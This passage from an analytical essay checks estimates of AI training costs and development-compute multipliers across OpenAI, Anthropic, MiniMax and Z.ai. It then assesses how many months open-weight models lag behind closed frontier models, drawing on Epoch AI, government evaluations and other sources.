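The ratios of 10, 4.4 and 8 are all above the 1.2 to 4 (median 2.2) that Cottier and colleagues assumed. This doesn't clearly show that the assumption was too low, because the paper's multiplier covers the development of one model, while the later ratios cover everything a company does to develop models, including basic research, abandoned projects and early work on models that come out a year or more later.

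BLOOM is a rare case with data for a single model. The final run's share of the project's energy implies a multiplier of about 2.7, well within the assumed range. This is only weak support for the range, because Cottier and colleagues already knew about BLOOM when they wrote the paper, and a public research project in 2022 may have worked quite differently from OpenAI.

OpenAI's 2024 spending offers a rougher test. Even at the top of the range, 4 times the cost of all its final runs is only $1.9 billion, which leaves $3.1 billion of development compute unexplained. Excluding the $2 billion for research, assuming none of it belonged to a particular model, still leaves $3 billion of training spending, about 6 times the cost of the final runs. Scope therefore explains a good part of the gap but probably not all of it.

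Some of the remaining gap may come from comparing a ratio in dollars with one in computing. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer FLOP. If experiments are half as efficient, OpenAI's ratio falls from 10 in dollars to 5.7 in FLOP, Z.ai's from 8 to 4.6 and MiniMax's from 4.4 to 2.7. Also using the narrower $3 billion figure lowers OpenAI's ratio to about 3.6, just inside the paper's range.

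OpenAI's multiplier falls below 4 only with both adjustments, and both are generous. The multiplier for a leading model in 2024 was therefore probably near the top of the paper's range or above it, and the median of 2.2 looks too low. The efficiency adjustment also doesn't support the paper's dollar figures. Cottier and colleagues applied the multiplier to hardware cost, so if experiments waste chip time, their $90 million estimate for developing GPT-4 leaves that waste out.

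This doesn't change the $1 billion projection, but it affects estimates of training costs based on company accounts. Dividing OpenAI's $5 billion by 2.2 would give $2.3 billion for its final training runs in 2024, nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate.

### What Anthropic's bill implies

Anthropic's accounts can at least give a rough range for what it spent on final training runs in 2026.

1. Start with the $18.8 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months.
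2. Assume that half went to development, which leaves $9.4 billion.
3. Assume that final runs took between 9.6% of this, as at OpenAI, and 22.6%, as at MiniMax.

All of Anthropic's final runs together then cost between $0.9 billion and $2.1 billion. Of the three inputs, only the $18.8 billion comes from the accounts. The result is proportional to each of the other two, so a 20% error in either changes it by 20%.

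| Share of compute going to development | Final runs take 5% of development | 9.6% (OpenAI) | 12.3% (Z.ai) | 22.6% (MiniMax) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0.4 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 50% | $0.5 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 60% (reported for 2025) | $0.6 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.4 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 73% (upper estimate, first half of 2026) | $0.7 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.7 billion | $3.1 billion |

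Half may be a little low for the development share, given the 60% reported for 2025 and the small serving cost in early 2026. On the other hand, OpenAI's 9.6% is probably a better guide to Anthropic than MiniMax's 22.6%. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the leaders can skip many experiments by learning from what the leaders have already tried. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this directly, by collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. However, Z.ai's low share doesn't fit the pattern, and three companies are too few to establish it.

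Timing also matters, because Anthropic's spending is rising so quickly that more than half of the nine-month total falls in the third quarter. If spending again runs one quarter ahead of release, models released by the end of September drew only on the $8.9 billion spent in the first half. The same assumptions then give $0.4 billion to $1.0 billion for all final runs in that half.

These totals cover several models. GPT-4.5 accounted for about 80% of OpenAI's spending on final runs in 2024. If Anthropic's largest run took a similar share of the nine-month total, it cost $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion. Anthropic owns very little of its hardware, so this is close to the cost at cloud prices. Halving it to approximate the amortised cost gives about $0.35 billion to $0.85 billion. The trend line was at about $0.72 billion in July 2026, in the upper part of that range.

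OpenAI could more easily pay for a very expensive run. If it spends the full $50 billion in 2026 and the same assumptions hold, its final runs would cost between $2.4 billion and $5.7 billion in total. But the method may have overestimated the cost of its largest run in 2025. Half of that year's $17 billion, multiplied by 9.6%, is about $0.8 billion. If the largest run took 80% of that, it would have cost about $650 million, well above the $490 million estimated for Grok 4. Either OpenAI had a larger run that nobody outside the company has identified, or it spread its training over more models, or final runs took a smaller share of its development compute than in 2024.

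## Checking the work on open and closed models

The companies with the largest computing budgets keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only through the developer or its partners. Other developers release open models, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. The lag between closed and open models is the time it takes an open model to reach a level of ability that a closed model has already reached. It gives a rough idea of how long a large budget keeps a company ahead.

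### The November 2024 report

Cottier led an Epoch AI report on this lag, *How far behind are open models?*, published in November 2024. His team looked at hundreds of notable models released since 2018 and compared open with closed models in two ways.

The first measure was benchmark scores, on which open models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months depending on the task, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a later paper on open models. Cottier told TIME that the best open model matched closed ones "with a lag of about one year". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out.

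The second measure was training compute, which had historically been a good guide to ability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25, so an open model took about 16 months to pass GPT-4 on compute, which agrees with the first measure for this pair.

TIME reported that the gap between open and closed models "could shrink even further" in 2025 if Meta released its next model, Llama 4, openly, as most people expected. *Beyond the Binary* omits this condition and says Epoch AI expected the gap to close rapidly. TIME's version is probably the better one to check, because TIME interviewed Cottier when the report came out. It gives no number, so only the predicted direction and the reason for it can be judged.

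### Right direction, wrong reason

At the end of 2024, the gap between open and closed models was still wide. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, beat Phi-4, then the best downloadable model, by 20 percentage points on a set of hard science questions and by 29 on difficult maths problems.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as comparable to o1 on a number of benchmarks. A LessWrong post that shares its title with Cottier's report, *How far behind are open models?*, counts 4.3 months from o1-preview, the first version of o1, to R1, and finds that the gap was at its smallest around then. R1 did not catch up everywhere. On WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, it still fell short of o1-preview, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

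Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 without its largest version, Behemoth. Artificial Analysis lists Scout, one of the smaller versions, as open. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions reports that Meta had discussed dropping Behemoth in favour of a closed model. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was closed.

Chinese companies released most of the leading open models after R1. In August 2025, Alibaba's Qwen was the highest-ranked open model on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November. Understanding AI called it arguably the best open model in the world, although it ranked only 14th overall on Epoch AI's index.

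The predicted direction was right, at least for early 2025, but the reason was wrong. R1 came out more than two months before Llama 4, so Llama 4 can't have caused the gap to narrow. The Llama 4 condition also assumed that open models would catch up through a rich company paying for a very large training run and giving away the result. DeepSeek instead reproduced a new training method within months, on a much smaller budget. Epoch AI puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's.

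R1 also made training compute a much worse measure of the lag. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from April 2026, used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of GPT-4's total. It is more than three years behind on compute, but that is not a reason to choose GPT-4 over it.

### Why months and points disagree

Epoch AI now measures the lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. In May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), averaged from 1 January to 28 May.

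The three-month lag is an average from January 2023 to October 2025, which includes most of the period in which Cottier's team had found a lag of about a year. Much of the difference must come from the method, so the two figures are not evidence that the lag fell by three quarters.

The index has risen by an average of about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress, not four. Most of that difference comes from how Epoch AI decides when an open model has caught up. It takes the best open model on each day and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculates them many times from resampled benchmark results, and an open model counts as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher,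 the lag would be six months.

The rest may come from closed models improving in steps. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on the stricter test. If closed models had improved smoothly between those two releases, they would have passed 151.6 in late September, almost seven months before Kimi K2.6.

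The lag in months also depends on how fast the best models improve. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. At the earlier speed, 8 points would have been about 13 months of progress. The lag can therefore shrink in months even if open models get no closer in points, and Epoch AI's two measurements of the gap, 7 and 8 points, don't show them getting closer.

### Measurements since May 2026

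By early December 2026, Epoch AI had published no newer general measurement of the lag between open and closed models, but its *Open-weight models* lists two narrower ones. Another page, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, tracks the lag on Artificial Analysis's general index. Two government bodies, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, have also tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. The CAISI figures below are the number of months between the release of GLM-5.2 and the release of the closed model CAISI considers similar.

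| Source | Ability tested | Best open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI, July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Furniture assembly from photos | not named | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

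The two general figures are both for GLM-5.2. Artificial Analysis's index puts it level with GPT-5.4, while CAISI puts it level with GPT-5.2, which is three months older. A difference of a month or two between studies is therefore weak evidence of whether open models are gaining on closed ones.

AISI's result is better evidence of change, because AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. The lag on Artificial Analysis's index also fell, from almost 10 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The LessWrong post suggests the opposite, because the smallest gap it reports is in early 2025.

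The gap between open and closed models can also depend heavily on one closed model. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a test of finding known errors in mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, found 77.4% of the errors, while GLM-5.3, the best open model, found 51.5%. But GLM-5.3 was about level with two other closed models, Claude Fable 5.1 (51.9%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (54.1%).

### Objections to a short lag

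One objection is that open models keep up by copying. Their developers can collect a closed model's answers and train on them, a practice often called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. The method clearly works up to a point. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 62.1% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 33.8%. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a rough guess, based on this and other patchy evidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It also notes that reasoning models usually need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own.

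Copying doesn't make the lag any less real, because someone who downloads the model gets the same ability wherever it came from. But if closed developers blocked this kind of collection, or sold their best models only to selected customers, open models would probably fall further behind.

A stronger objection is that open developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks. The LessWrong post compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Open models trail by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Epoch AI accepts that such tuning may make its own estimate too low. The government tests are somewhat reassuring, since AISI and CAISI chose their own evaluations and still found lags of 4 to 7 months. But much of that evidence comes from cyber tasks, which may not be typical. Six to ten months seems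 a fairer estimate of the general lag than four.

Closed developers also hold back some of their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons, and a model without enough public results gets no score on the index. There is no good way to correct for this. The measured lag is still the right number for comparing what people can use, but it is a minimum estimate of how far ahead the leading companies are internally.

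### Who can afford to be first

Cottier and his co-authors warned in their 2024 paper on training costs that, if costs kept growing, only the best-funded organisations could finance frontier models. Taken literally, this has held up well, because the paper counts a model as frontier only if it ranks in the top ten by training compute, and most of the open models that caught up in 2025 and 2026 used far too little compute to qualify.

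The warning matters mainly because people care about what models can do, though, and being first to a capability, unlike catching up, takes a huge budget. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. According to Epoch AI, the top two models on the index in November 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI can also afford to try, but few other companies can.

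The money buys them a short lead. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months.

Matching a level of ability later is much cheaper than reaching it first. Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scores 148.2 on the index, slightly above Grok 4's 147.4. It came out six and a half months after Grok 4 and used about 1/86 of the training compute. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, Kimi K2.5's final training run would have cost less than $6 million, compared with $490 million for Grok 4. This is an extreme case because Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the May 2025 version of R1 are a more typical pair. They score almost the same, and R1 came out three months later with about an eighth of the compute.

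Catching up takes more than the $6 million that a final training run can cost. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent between $140 million and $220 million on development compute in a year, and they also needed skilled researchers. A well-funded start-up, a large university consortium or most governments could afford that. Using the finished model costs far less. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less.

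Rising costs have left fewer companies competing to reach each new level of ability first, but those companies haven't been the only ones at that level for long. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls it surprising that the leading closed models did not pull further ahead, given how much more compute they had.

That could change, because more companies are able to catch up than are willing to release the resulting models openly. Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases, while Baidu moved towards open ones after R1. Compute may also become a tighter limit for Chinese developers, who face American export controls on chips. In a November 2026 report, Cottier estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may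 be widening.
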